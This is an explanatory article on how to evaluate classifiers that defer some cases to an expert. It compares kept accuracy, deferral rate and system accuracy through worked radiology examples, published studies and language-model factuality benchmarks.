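# Accuracy and deferral rate: how to compare classifiers that pass some cases to an expert

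## What is a deferring classifier, and what can be counted about it?

A classifier is a program that assigns each case to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might label a chest X-ray "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", or an online post "hate speech" or "acceptable". A deferring classifier can also leave a case undecided and pass it to an expert, which may be a person or a larger, slower model. Older papers call leaving a case undecided "rejection" or "abstention", and many of them don't include an expert.

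A deferring classifier is harder to evaluate than an ordinary one because its developers usually report accuracy only on the cases it answered. They can change which cases those are by adjusting a single setting.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, motivate the design with the X-ray case. They write that neural networks can detect pneumonia better than radiologists, but that many obstacles to full automation remain, and a program that sorts scans for the radiologist is a step towards it. Suppose the program gives one scan a 0.97 probability of pneumonia and another 0.55. It uses each probability to compute a deferral score, which is high when passing the scan to the radiologist looks worthwhile. The simplest score is the classifier's uncertainty, one minus the probability of its most likely answer, which is 0.03 for the first scan and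 0.45 for the second. The program defers scans that score above a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.20, it answers the first scan itself and passes the second to the radiologist.

The program's doubt is a rather crude score, because the hospital wants to know whether the radiologist is more likely than the program to be right about a particular scan. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2024) reports that most current methods try to estimate this. A program can also be unreliable on a case for more than one reason. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) separates ambiguity, where sick and healthy patients produce similar scans, from novelty, where the scan resembles nothing in the training data, for example because a sensor is broken. A score that detects ambiguity can miss novelty entirely.

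Only the order of the scores matters for setting the threshold. To send a fifth of all scans to the radiologist, an engineer ranks a batch of trial scans by score and sets the threshold where the top fifth begins. Moving the threshold to where the top two fifths begin doubles the number of scans the radiologist receives without changing the classifier.

### Reject option, learning to defer, cascade

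Three lines of research share this mechanism and differ in what happens to a case after the classifier lets go of it.

When a classifier has a *reject option*, the cases it declines are left out of the count. The idea comes from machines that read printed characters. Chow's *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions* (1957) assigned separate weights to correct readings, wrong readings and refusals to read a character. In 1970, Chow worked out how the error rate and the reject rate trade off in the best possible system. A modern branch, selective classification, limits how often the program may decline instead of setting a penalty for declining. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) defines such a system as a pair of functions, one that classifies and one that selects which cases to classify. The definition does not include anyone who handles the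 declined cases.

*Learning to defer* takes the expert's decisions into account, including the mistakes. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel introduced the term in *Predict Responsibly* (2017) for a two-stage system in which a model either predicts or passes, and an outside decision-maker decides the cases it passes. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), which dates the paper to 2018, credits them with including the human expert's decisions in the cost that the system tries to minimise. *Predict Responsibly* argues for this with a skin-cancer example. A model finds melanomas without pigment hard to recognise, so a rule based only on its doubt would pass them to the doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the model should answer despite its doubt. With other diseases, the doctor may be so skilled that the model should pass even cases on which it is fairly confident.

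Madras and colleagues also proved that learning to defer has the same objective as the reject option if the expert's loss is the same on every case. The reject option adds a constant penalty for each passed case, while learning to defer adds the expert's loss on that case. The reject option is therefore the special case in which the expert does equally well on every case, as a radiologist is unlikely to do.

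In a *model cascade*, the expert is a second model that is larger and more expensive to run. Commonly, a small model answers when its confidence exceeds a threshold and otherwise passes the case to the large model. Madras and colleagues described their own system as a cascade, allowed the second stage to be a proprietary black-box model, and cited an earlier cascade by Wang and co-workers whose stages learn together. Cases are counted the same way in a cascade as in a radiology department, but an evaluator can more practically run the large model on every test case, including those the small model kept. Few hospitals would pay radiologists to read scans that the program had already settled.

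### The four counts

In an invented example, a hospital's program receives 1,000 scans, answers 800 and defers 200. The hospital later learns every patient's true diagnosis, and its engineers have recorded the answer the program would have given on each deferred scan. Each scan then falls into one of four cells.

| | Classifier right | Classifier wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 760 | 40 | 800 |
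| Deferred | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Condessa, Bioucas-Dias and Kovačević (2015) build their measures on the same partition in *Performance measures for classification systems with rejection*. The upper row holds the answers sent out without a human check. In the lower row, the 60 are scans where deferral gave the hospital a chance to avoid a mistake, and the 140 are scans where the program had the right answer but the radiologist still spent time on them. Without deferral, the program would have been right on 900 scans, or 90%.

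To evaluate the whole arrangement, the hospital also needs to know how the radiologist did on the 200 deferred scans. Suppose she gets 180 right.

| Measure | How to count it | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Deferral rate, d | deferred ÷ all cases | 200 / 1,000 = 20% |
| Coverage, 1 − d | kept ÷ all cases | 800 / 1,000 = 80% |
| Kept accuracy, A | kept and right ÷ kept | 760 / 800 = 95% |
| Undetected error rate, u | kept and wrong ÷ all cases | 40 / 1,000 = 4% |
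| System accuracy, S | (kept and right + expert right) ÷ all cases | 940 / 1,000 = 94% |

Kept accuracy (A) and the undetected error rate (u) both depend on the same 40 mistakes, which are 5% of the 800 scans the program kept and 4% of all 1,000 scans. The two are related by u = (1 − d)(1 − A), here 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.04. In the literature, 1 − A is called *selective risk*, the chance that an answer is wrong given that the program kept the case. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) describes it as the risk of a "silent" failure and recommends it for telling a patient how far to trust an answer the system has accepted. For that patient the figure is 5%. A manager who wants to know how many of next year's patients will go home with an unchecked wrong answer needs the 4%, because the risk to all patients also depends on how many scans the program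 keeps.

System accuracy is the average of the program's and the expert's accuracy, weighted by the share of cases each decides: S = (1 − d)A + d × (the expert's accuracy on the deferred cases), which in the example is 0.76 + 0.18 = 0.94. Mozannar and Sontag write the remaining 6% as the system's zero-one loss; four points of it come from the program and two from the radiologist. S is lower than A, 94% against 95%, even though the radiologist clearly helped, because A leaves out the 200 deferred scans and S includes them, and the radiologist was right on only 90% of those. Since A and S cover different cases, a paper that reports A for one method and S for another doesn't show which method is more accurate.

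With a pure reject option, S does not exist, because nobody answers the deferred cases. *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers* (Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas, 2023) lists the score on the kept cases and the coverage as the main existing metrics for judging such a classifier from outside. These correspond to A and d above.

### What A and d leave open

For 1,000 scans, a kept accuracy A of 95% and a deferral rate d of 20% determine every count in the upper row of the table, which has 800 kept scans, 760 right and 40 wrong. They determine only the total in the lower row, 200 deferred scans. The classifier could be right on any number of those 200, so its accuracy on all 1,000 could be anywhere from (1 − d)A = 76% to (1 − d)A + d = 96%.

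At the lower end, the program would have got every deferred scan wrong. Its score would then have picked out only mistakes for the radiologist, which is about as well as a score can do. At the upper end, the program would have got every deferred scan right. It would then be 96% accurate if it answered everything but 95% accurate on the scans it keeps, so deferring scans at random would have worked better. If the radiologist gets 180 of the 200 deferred scans right, system accuracy is 94% in both hospitals. She has raised it from 76% in the hospital at the lower end and lowered it from 96% in the one at the upper end, even though A, d and S are the same in both.

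We need at least one more number to fill in the lower row, and the classifier's accuracy with no deferral is enough. Condessa and colleagues use it in a measure they call classification quality, which is the share of cases that the program either keeps and gets right or defers and would have got wrong. If d is the deferral rate, classification quality equals 2A(1 − d) + d − A(0), where A(0) is the accuracy at zero deferral. It is 82% for the hospital in the table, 96% for the extreme hospital where the hidden answers are all wrong, and 76% for the one where they are all right.

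Choe and colleagues object to rewarding bad hidden answers. Their own measure, the *counterfactual score*, is how well the classifier would have performed if it had not been allowed to abstain, and it reverses the ranking of the two extreme hospitals. Their example is a customer who tries the free version of an image-recognition service, which declines some pictures, before paying for the full version, which declines none. They also mention safety-critical systems that fall back on the hidden answers in an emergency. Both measures seem right for their own purpose. Classification quality measures how well the classifier chooses which cases to defer, while the counterfactual score measures how well it classifies when it can't defer. A hospital whose radiologist is always on duty has more use for classification quality.

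Whether anyone can see the hidden answers depends on practical circumstances. A development team with its own labelled test set can run the classifier on every case, which Palomba and colleagues treat as the favourable situation. An outside auditor may get no answers for the deferred scans, because the owner does not want to share them or because running the model costs money. In some designs the answers never exist. For example, the "separated" rejector described by Hendrickx and colleagues filters out deferred cases before they reach the classifier.

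Choe and colleagues show that when a deferral rule is deterministic, an outsider cannot tell how well the classifier would do on the cases it defers, since it could be arbitrarily bad on them. They propose adding randomness to the rule so that every kind of case has at least a small probability of being answered. Palomba and colleagues call this requirement impractical for deferring systems. When the hidden answers are unavailable, they compare only cases close to the threshold on either side, which gives an estimate for borderline scans but none for the rest.

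In daily operation, the radiologist sees only the deferred scans, so nobody checks the 800 kept ones and the 40 mistakes among them go uncorrected. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), a study of language models that pass queries to overloaded experts, starts from this problem. The deferral policy has to learn from human feedback that arrives late and only on some cases, and the policy's own deferrals determine which cases those are. A complete table therefore requires a test set with the correct answer and the classifier's answer for every case. Calculating S also requires the expert's answers on the deferred cases.

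### Why the share deferred matters

A hospital buys the program to save its radiologists' time, and d measures how much of that time deferred scans still take. If the hospital cared only about accuracy, it could send every scan to its best radiologists. At six minutes per reading, the 200 deferred scans take 20 hours. A policy that defers 400 takes 40 hours, regardless of its effect on accuracy. Hendrickx and colleagues consider a model inadequate for practical use if it nearly always answers but has low accuracy, or if it has high accuracy but rarely answers.

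The National Bureau of Standards' May 1961 survey, *Automatic Character Recognition*, worked out how many documents a reading machine could reject before it stopped paying for itself. An office with 50 keypunch operators, at $4,000 a year each, spends $200,000 a year on salaries. A $300,000 reader written off over five years adds $60,000 a year, and the office must still pay enough operators to type the rejected documents by hand.

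| Documents rejected | Operators kept | Yearly cost with the reader |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20 | $140,000 |
| 60% | 30 | $180,000 |
| 70% | 35 | $200,000 |

At a 70% reject rate the saving is gone, however accurately the machine reads the other 30%. The survey advised halving such limits for safety. It also noted that a high reject rate can be attractive, because a threshold strict enough to reject every ambiguous character could keep true misreadings negligible. One machine already in use, at the Atlantic City Electric Company, reportedly rejected 2% of its input "with no errors as yet discovered". A stronger claim would be hard to support, since no operator looks again at the documents the machine accepts.

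The burden of a deferral is not always a salary. *Learning with Rejection* gives the examples of further medical tests and of a telephone system that hands the caller to a human representative, and says that such burdens are often easier to accept than a wrong answer. The office that still has 35 keyboard operators may be an exception.

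## Why does accuracy on the kept cases rise when more cases are deferred?

Each deferral shrinks the denominator of kept accuracy, so the figure can change even though the program reads scans no better or worse than before. Suppose a program reads 1,000 scans and would get 850 right and 150 wrong. If it defers one scan it would have got wrong, 850 of the remaining 999 answers are right, and kept accuracy rises from 85.00% to 85.09%. If it defers one it would have got right, kept accuracy falls to 84.98%.

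Deferring one error raises kept accuracy nearly six times as much as deferring one right answer lowers it. The program can therefore defer five right answers along with one error and still raise its kept accuracy slightly. The higher kept accuracy already is, the more right answers a developer can have the program defer per error and still raise it further. At 95%, the program can defer 18 right answers for each error and still gain.

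Accuracy on the kept cases rises whenever the next batch of deferred cases has a higher error rate than the cases still kept. A deferral score can therefore raise it even if the score is only slightly better than random at picking out errors. For example, if the classifier is wrong on 15% of all cases, deferring a group with a 16% error rate is enough to raise accuracy on the rest.

On average, deferring cases at random doesn't raise accuracy on the kept cases. If the program defers 400 of the 1,000 scans this way, it removes about 60 errors and 340 correct answers, and it is still right on about 85% of the 600 scans it keeps. Accuracy in a single draw might be a percentage point higher or lower. The undetected error rate does fall, from 15% to 9%, because the program answers fewer scans.

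Deferring more cases can lower accuracy on the kept cases if the confidence score ranks cases badly. Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, prove that the error rate among answered questions falls steadily as a system answers fewer of them, provided its confidence score ranks questions by how likely the answer is to be right. This condition seems to fail in their results on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions. Their system built on the language model Flan-T5 had an error rate of 44% when it answered every question, 45.1% when it declined a tenth of them, and 46.3% when it declined a fifth. Its error rate on the declined fifth must therefore have been only about 35%. All six language models they tried had a higher error rate on this dataset when answering 80% of the questions than when answering all of them. The paper describes error as falling sharply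 with abstention, so error rates presumably start to fall once the systems decline more than a fifth of the questions. With the same scoring method on SciFact, a set of scientific claims, declining a fifth of the claims cut Flan-T5's error rate from 60.5% to 49.6%.

With a score that works, kept accuracy can reach 100% at very different deferral rates. An ideal policy for the 1,000 scans would defer the 150 errors and keep the 850 right answers. A policy that ranks one error among its most confident answers might have to defer 900 scans to reach the same 100%, including 750 that the program had read correctly. Condessa and colleagues point out in their work on performance measures that any policy that defers all the errors has perfect kept accuracy, however many right answers it also defers.

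### Two policies for one classifier

Suppose two policies use this program, with its 850 right answers and 150 errors, and differ only in their deferral score and threshold. Policy A defers 100 scans, including 60 of the errors, so the program keeps 900 scans with 90 errors and is 90.0% accurate on them. Policy B defers 400 scans, including 120 of the errors, so the program keeps 600 scans with 30 errors, for a kept accuracy of 95.0%.

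Policy B's clear lead on those two figures depends on the two thresholds, and the engineers can move either one. The comparison changes once both policies defer the same number of scans.

| Deferred | Policy | Errors caught | Right answers deferred | Errors kept | Kept accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | A | 60 | 40 | 90 of 900 | 90.0% |
| 100 | B | 45 | 55 | 105 of 900 | 88.3% |
| 100 | Random | 15 | 85 | 135 of 900 | 85.0% |
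| 400 | A | 130 | 270 | 20 of 600 | 96.7% |
| 400 | B | 120 | 280 | 30 of 600 | 95.0% |
| 400 | Random | 60 | 340 | 90 of 600 | 85.0% |

Policy A is more accurate on the kept cases at both 100 and 400 deferrals because its score puts more of the program's errors near the top of the list. Policy B's reported accuracy was higher because it deferred four times as many scans.

No policy that deferred 100 scans could have matched policy B's 95.0%. Even if a flawless score had picked 100 errors to defer, the program would have kept 850 right answers out of 900, which is 94.4%. Whether the hospital should defer 100 scans or 400 is a separate decision that depends on how much a deferral costs and how well the radiologist reads the deferred scans.

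Published comparisons can have the same problem. Condessa, Bioucas-Dias and Kovačević (2015), in *Robust Hyperspectral Image Classification with Rejection Fields*, state that kept accuracy, even when reported with the rejected fraction, cannot directly compare two classifiers that reject different fractions. Their program labels each pixel of an aerial image by what covers the ground, such as corn or woods. Trained on 480 labelled pixels, it labelled 84.2% of the image correctly. They then compared two ways to use 50 more labelled pixels. Adding them to the training set raised accuracy to 86.5% with every pixel labelled. Using them to choose a rejection threshold gave a kept accuracy of 91.2%, with 12.8% of pixels rejected.

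For the same 50 pixels, accuracy was 91.2% with the threshold and 86.5% with retraining. Most of that gap came from leaving rejected pixels out of the denominator. On classification quality, which also gives credit for rejected errors, the threshold still did better, but only by 87.0% to 86.5%. The authors also note that setting a threshold takes less computation than retraining.

### How many errors each extra deferral catches

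The average number of errors caught per deferral doesn't show how quickly the rate falls as more cases are deferred. Policy A's first 100 deferrals catch 60 errors, and its next 300 catch 70, or about 23 per hundred. Policy B catches 45 errors in its first 100 deferrals and 25 per hundred in its next 300. Policy B's later deferrals catch slightly more errors than policy A's, but only because policy A had already caught many of those errors in its first 100. A high catch rate among later deferrals can mean that the score chose the earlier ones poorly.

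*Geometric Calibration and Neutral Zones for Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Class Classification* (Das, Dasgupta and Dutta, 2025) gives enough detail to follow this decline step by step. Its classifier labels adeno-associated viruses, which carry genetic material into cells in gene therapy, as empty or as containing single-stranded or double-stranded DNA. A wrong label can lead to an immune response in a patient. The classifier defers cases in a "neutral zone", where its probabilities are too far from certainty. In the paper's main result, the error rate falls from 16.8% to 6.9% when the classifier defers 34.5% of cases.

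The network misclassified 52 of the 310 test cases. Calibration, which adjusts the network's predicted probabilities to bring them closer to observed frequencies, corrected one of those errors, leaving 51 (16.5%) before any cases were deferred. The paper reports error rates at several thresholds as percentages, and the counts below are calculated from those percentages.

| Deferred in total | Errors among kept cases | Newly deferred | Errors among the newly deferred |
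|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51 of 310 (16.5%) | – | – |
| 83 (26.8%) | 19 of 227 (8.4%) | 83 | 32 (39%) |
| 107 (34.5%) | 14 of 203 (6.9%) | 24 | 5 (21%) |
| 128 (41.3%) | 10 of 182 (5.5%) | 21 | 4 (19%) |
| 155 (50%) | 6 of 155 (3.9%) | 27 | 4 (15%) |
| 248 (about 80%) | 0 of 62 (0%) | 93 | 6 (6%) |

At the threshold the researchers chose, 37 of the 107 deferred cases were errors, or 35%. (The share is 36% if calculated from the headline error rate of 16.8%, which includes the error that calibration had already fixed.) Deferring 107 cases at random would have caught about 18 errors. Raising the deferral rate from 34.5% to 50% lowers the error rate on the kept cases from 6.9% to 3.9%, but it takes 48 more deferrals, and only 8 of them are errors. That is 17%, almost exactly the share an expert would find by picking at random from the original 310 cases.

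At that point, the score still finds errors better than random selection would. Only 6.9% of the cases then left with the classifier were errors, so picking 48 of them at random would have caught about 3 errors, while selecting by score caught 8. Five right answers now go to the expert with every error, but accuracy on the kept cases still rises because the error rate among those 48 cases, 17%, is well above 6.9%.

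Deferral is much less efficient at removing the last errors. Das and colleagues report that removing every error requires deferring about 80% of cases, which they call impractical. At that rate, accuracy on the kept cases is 100%, but the classifier has also deferred roughly 197 of its 259 correct answers.

The later rows of the table are based on four to six errors each, so one more or one fewer would change them noticeably. When Das and colleagues repeated the evaluation on five different splits of the data, the error rate at their chosen threshold was 7.1%, plus or minus 5.5 percentage points. The general decline is probably more reliable than any single row.

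The researchers also compared four calibration methods and the uncalibrated network, with each threshold set to defer 34.5% of cases. All five versions deferred between 70% and 73% of the cases they would have got wrong. Simpler deferral scores, such as the highest class probability, separated errors from right answers about as well as the geometric score did. The researchers conclude that the gain comes mainly from deferring uncertain cases, and hardly from the choice of calibration method. The drop from 16.8% to 6.9% could not have shown this, because it is the difference between a classifier that defers nothing and one that defers a third of its cases.

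### Attempted accuracy in language-model benchmarks

A language model that replies "I don't know" to a factual question is using a reject option. Benchmarks of factual recall count such replies as "not attempted" or "hedged", and several report accuracy on the attempted questions, which is the same as kept accuracy. Two benchmarks from 2025 also report the share of questions attempted. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) tests 13 models on 1,000 short questions. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) includes 2,104 questions that models must answer from memory. In both benchmarks, models with almost the same accuracy on attempted questions can differ greatly in the share of questions they attempt.

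| Benchmark by | Model | Attempted | Right among attempted | Right among all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haas and colleagues | Claude Opus 4 | 35.5% | 54.1% | 19.2% |
| Haas and colleagues | GPT-5 | 94.6% | 53.8% | 50.9% |
| Cheng and colleagues | GPT-5 mini | 32.4% | 49.6% | 16.0% |
| Cheng and colleagues | GPT-5.1 | 88.7% | 48.7% | 43.2% |

Claude Opus 4 answered 192 of the 1,000 questions correctly and GPT-5 answered 509. Attempted accuracy still puts Claude Opus 4 ahead, second among the 13 models, while accuracy over all questions puts it ninth. If GPT-5 had declined questions at random until it attempted only 355, as Claude Opus 4 did, its expected attempted accuracy would still be 53.8%, 0.3 points behind. If its choice of which questions to decline were even slightly better than random, it would probably come out ahead at that rate. The published figures can't settle this, because these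 are different models and their answers to the questions they declined are unknown. Policies A and B, by contrast, shared one classifier with a recorded answer for every scan.

Declining more questions can also be a strength. On the memory questions in the FACTS set, GPT-5 attempted 86.7% and OpenAI's earlier model o3 attempted 98.1%. GPT-5 had higher accuracy on the questions it attempted, 64.3% against 58.2%. Per 1,000 questions asked, it gave about 13 fewer right answers than o3 and about 100 fewer wrong ones, a trade that many users would accept.

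How a benchmark scores wrong answers determines when a model should guess. The main FACTS score is accuracy over all questions, so wrong answers and declined questions both score zero. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that guessing is the best strategy under that score, while accuracy on attempted questions "incentivizes hedging". Both benchmarks therefore also report F1, the harmonic mean of the two accuracies. It equals twice the number of right answers divided by the number of questions asked plus the number attempted. Answering wrongly instead of declining increases the denominator, so F1 penalises errors, though rather weakly.

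*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 6,000 questions from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, gives one point for a right answer, takes one away for a wrong answer and gives zero for a declined question. It then scales the average to run from −100 to 100. It also tells each model beforehand that declining is better than being wrong. The four scoring rules require quite different chances of being right before a guess is worthwhile.

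| Measure | An extra attempt raises the score if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|
| Accuracy over all questions | 0% |
| Attempted accuracy | the model's current attempted accuracy |
| F1 | half the model's current F1 |
| *AA-Omniscience* index | 50% |

GPT-5 mini would lower its attempted accuracy by answering a question it had a 45% chance of getting right. It would raise its F1 score, which is 24.2, with any guess that had better than a 12% chance of being right. Under both measures, the threshold above which guessing helps depends on the model's own results, so a weak model can gain from less likely guesses than a strong one can. Under the fixed penalty, the threshold is 50% for every model.

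When questions are hard and wrong answers carry a fixed penalty, a model can rank well by declining to answer. A model that declines everything scores zero on the *AA-Omniscience* index, and Jackson and colleagues note that this would have placed it fourth of the 36 models they tested. They considered the case rare in practice, since the two lowest attempt rates they saw were 42% and 65%. Stronger models have since made a score of zero much less competitive. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 edition, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a score of 54. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, but a net score of 46, which implies that it answered about 22% of all the questions wrongly.

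Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest at 4%, but it isn't among the top three on the net score. A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero.

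## How much of the combined accuracy is due to the expert?

Once a radiologist has read the deferred scans, the hospital can work out system accuracy, S, over all its scans. S rises when the program picks the right scans to defer. It also rises when the radiologist is simply better than the program, however the program picks. To separate the two, take the same program as before, with 850 right answers and 150 errors on 1,000 scans, and suppose the radiologist is right on 95% of any group of scans she receives. (Real experts may do worse on the cases a classifier defers.)

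Policy A defers 100 scans. The program gets 810 of the other 900 right and the radiologist gets 95 of her 100 right, so the combined accuracy, S, is 90.5%. Policy B defers 400 scans. The program gets 570 of the other 600 right and the radiologist gets 380 of her 400 right, so S is 95.0%.

The hospital could also pick scans at random instead of using a deferral score. If it sends 700 scans to the radiologist this way, she gets 665 right and the program gets about 255 of the remaining 300 right. S is then 92.0%, which is higher than under policy A. If the hospital sends her all 1,000 scans, S is 95.0%, the same as under policy B, without any contribution from the program.

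### Reference lines for system accuracy

Let C be the classifier's accuracy on all cases and E the expert's accuracy on all cases. Under random deferral, both of them get a typical mix of cases, so on average

S(random) = (1 − d)C + dE.

This is a straight line when plotted against the deferral rate d, running from C, where the classifier decides every case, to E, where the expert does. In the example, the line rises from 85% to 95%, and every 100 extra deferrals add one percentage point. If the radiologist were right on 99% of scans, every 100 extra deferrals would add 1.4 points. The line would slope downwards if the radiologist were less accurate than the classifier.

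A reader needs three other lines on the same plot. Two are flat lines showing the accuracy of the classifier alone, C, and the expert alone, E. The third, perfect deferral, shows the highest accuracy that any policy could reach at each deferral rate with this classifier and this expert. To reach it, a policy must defer only cases that the classifier gets wrong and the expert gets right, until none remain.

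| Scans deferred | Random deferral | Policy B's score | Policy A's score | Perfect deferral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.0% | 85.0% | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| 100 | 86.0% | 89.0% | 90.5% | 95.0% |
| 400 | 89.0% | 95.0% | 96.0% | 99.2% |
| 1,000 | 95.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |

Perfect deferral levels off at about 99.2% because the radiologist can correct only about 142 of the program's 150 errors. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) plot this kind of upper bound for pairs of image classifiers in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, using an oracle that checks both models' answers against the correct label. A working system could not do this because it would not have the correct label when deciding whether to defer.

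Some papers compute a weaker upper bound by deferring the classifier's errors without checking whether the expert can correct them. In the example, this bound is 94.5% at 100 deferrals instead of 95.0%, because the radiologist also misses five of those scans. The two bounds differ more when the expert is less reliable.

The *gain over random deferral* is S minus the value of the random line at the same deferral rate. Policy A raises accuracy from 85.0% to 90.5%. One point of that increase comes from giving 100 scans to a better reader, and the other 4.5 points come from choosing which 100. Policy B adds ten points, four from giving scans to the better reader and six from choosing which ones.

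If the expert is equally accurate on every case, her accuracy doesn't affect the gain over random deferral. Subtracting the random line from S leaves (1 − d)(A − C), where A is the accuracy on the kept cases. For example, if the hospital replaces its radiologist with one who is right on 99% of scans, policy B's system accuracy rises from 95.0% to 96.6%, but its gain stays at 6.0 points because the program still defers the same scans.

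Gains at different deferral rates are not comparable. Policy B's gain of 6.0 points at 400 deferrals is larger than policy A's 4.5 at 100, but policy A's score has the larger gain at both rates, with 4.5 points against 3.0 at 100 deferrals and 7.0 against 6.0 at 400. Every policy has zero gain when it defers no cases or all of them, because there is then no choice of which cases to defer.

Comparing a method with the expert alone matters most when the method defers nearly every case. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) includes a test on housing data in which the method defers 91% of cases to a single expert. The base model in this test predicts numbers instead of classes. Comparing the method with that model would mostly measure how good the expert is, so the paper also reports the squared error of the expert alone and of random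 deferral at the same 91% rate. The method has a lower error than both.

Policy B is only as accurate as the expert alone, but the radiologist reads 400 cases instead of 1,000. At six minutes a reading, that saves the radiologist 60 hours. So whether equal accuracy is a success depends on what the hospital wanted from the program.

### A cap on deferrals

*In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer* (Cao, Mozannar and colleagues, 2023) contains the clearest published case of near-equal system accuracy at very different deferral rates. It compares four ways of training a deferring classifier. The symmetric methods treat deferral as one more class during training, and the asymmetric methods handle it separately. Mozannar and Sontag proposed the symmetric softmax method in 2020. One test used CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs in ten classes, such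 as cats and trucks, with recorded human answers.

| Method | System error | Share deferred | Error, at most 10% deferred | Error, at most 30% deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric softmax | 3.82% | 58.7% | 50.25% | 31.47% |
| Symmetric one-versus-all | 4.30% | 62.9% | 52.75% | 33.23% |
| Asymmetric one-versus-all | 4.00% | 7.3% | 4.00% | 4.00% |
| Asymmetric softmax (Cao and colleagues) | 3.65% | 5.8% | 3.65% | 3.65% |

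The two softmax methods differ by 0.17 points in system error, but one passes about ten times as many cases to people as the other.

The last two columns give what Cao and colleagues call *budgeted error*. If a method defers more images than the cap allows, they use the classifier's answers for the excess, choosing the images on which they estimate the expert to be least accurate. The asymmetric methods defer less than 10%, so the cap doesn't affect them. For the symmetric softmax method, the classifier has to label another 48.7% of all images, and the error rate rises by 46.4 percentage points.

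A classifier trained to defer can be poor on these images because it is trained to minimise the errors of the whole system, and its own answer to a deferred case doesn't affect that total. For example, a program that always deferred children's scans could reach the lowest possible loss without being able to read one. Cao and colleagues point out that even the best possible deferring classifier may therefore be inaccurate on the cases it defers. They also prove that coming close to the minimum of their own training loss keeps both the system's error and the classifier's error on all cases low.

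Their tests with a simulated expert fit this explanation. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, they gave the expert a 94% chance of being right on images from some classes and had it guess on the rest. When the expert knew 20, 40 or 60 classes, the symmetric softmax method deferred 22%, 42% and 60% of images. It seems to have deferred roughly all the images from classes the expert knew. In the 60-class case, capping deferrals at 10% raised its system error from 18.7% to 59.4%, while the error of their own method rose from 19.3% to 22.9%.

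In that 60-class case, the expert alone would be right on only about 57% of images, so a system that is right on 81% has gained from combining the expert with the classifier. A high deferral rate does not make a method bad for someone who can pay for all those expert answers.

The sizes of the jumps under the cap are harder to explain. On CIFAR-10H, the classifier took back 48.7% of the images and error rose by 46.4 points, so it must have been wrong on at least 95% of those images. Guessing among ten classes would be wrong on 90%. On chest X-rays checked for a single finding, with two possible answers, all four methods deferred more than 80% of the scans, and a 10% cap raised their error from about 10% to between 72% and 78%. That requires the classifiers to be wrong on 81% to 90% of the scans they took back, whereas a lack of training on those cases would more likely make them wrong on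 about half. The calculation may have counted some scans as errors regardless of the classifier's answer. The difference in deferral rates does not depend on this calculation, but the figure of 50% should be treated with some caution.

Cao and colleagues also list as a limitation that they designed their method without a cap on questions to the expert. They applied the cap after training, so the budgeted figures do not show how well any of the four methods would do if trained for a 10% limit from the start.

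### Deferring to a reasoning model

A more recent study, *System Switch* (Bailo, 2026), reports nearly all the reference lines for language models. It tested small, fast models that choose commands in the video game *Doom*, such as "attack" or "open a door". Each small model passed its least confident decisions to a larger model that reasons before it answers. The test had 600 questions, and an answer counted as right if it matched the label a rule-based program gave the game state. The column for random deferral below follows from each model's accuracy on its own.

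| Small model | Larger model | Small alone | Larger alone | 30% deferred at random | 30% deferred by confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laya | Qwen3.6 | 56% | 69% | 60% | 75% |
| Kev 9B | Qwen3.6 | 60% | 69% | 63% | 62% |
| Laya | Gemma 4 | 56% | 50% | 54% | 67% |
| doomGemma | Qwen3.6 | 86% | 69% | 81% | 84% |

Without deferral, Kev 9B is the more accurate of the first two small models. Deferral raises its accuracy from 60% to 62%, but deferring random questions would have raised it as much, so the whole improvement is due to the larger model. Deferral raises Laya's accuracy from 56% to 75%. Of those 19 points, about 4 come from using the larger model and about 15 from which questions Laya defers.

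Gemma 4 is less accurate than Laya over all questions, so passing it questions at random would lower accuracy. But Gemma 4 is much more accurate than Laya on the questions where Laya is least confident, and passing it those brings the pair's accuracy to 67%, well above that of either model alone. An expert can therefore be worth consulting even if it is less accurate on average.

With doomGemma, a small model trained for this game, deferral by confidence beats random deferral by 3 points, but the combined system is still less accurate than doomGemma alone. The confidence score picks out questions on which doomGemma is weaker than usual, but Qwen3.6 is even weaker on many of them. The best policy here is to defer nothing. The gain over random deferral doesn't show this, so the plot also needs a line for the classifier's accuracy alone.

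Bailo describes Laya's 75% as close to the 76% of a "perfect selector". That selector defers only Laya's mistakes, whether or not Qwen3.6 can correct them, so it is the weaker of the two upper bounds. It gains 20 points by deferring 30% of questions, which implies that Qwen3.6 corrects about two thirds of Laya's mistakes. A policy that deferred only those correctable mistakes, about 29% of all questions, would reach roughly 85%. Laya is about ten points below that bound, compared with one point below the selector.

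The claim that the pair beats both of its members is also less certain than the gain over random deferral. Bailo chose Laya and the 30% rate after seeing results on the same 600 questions. He also ran 500 repetitions in which he chose them on half of the recorded games and measured on the other half. The gain over random deferral was then 13 points (95% interval 8 to 18), and the lead over the better of the two models alone was 5 points (95% interval −12 to 11).

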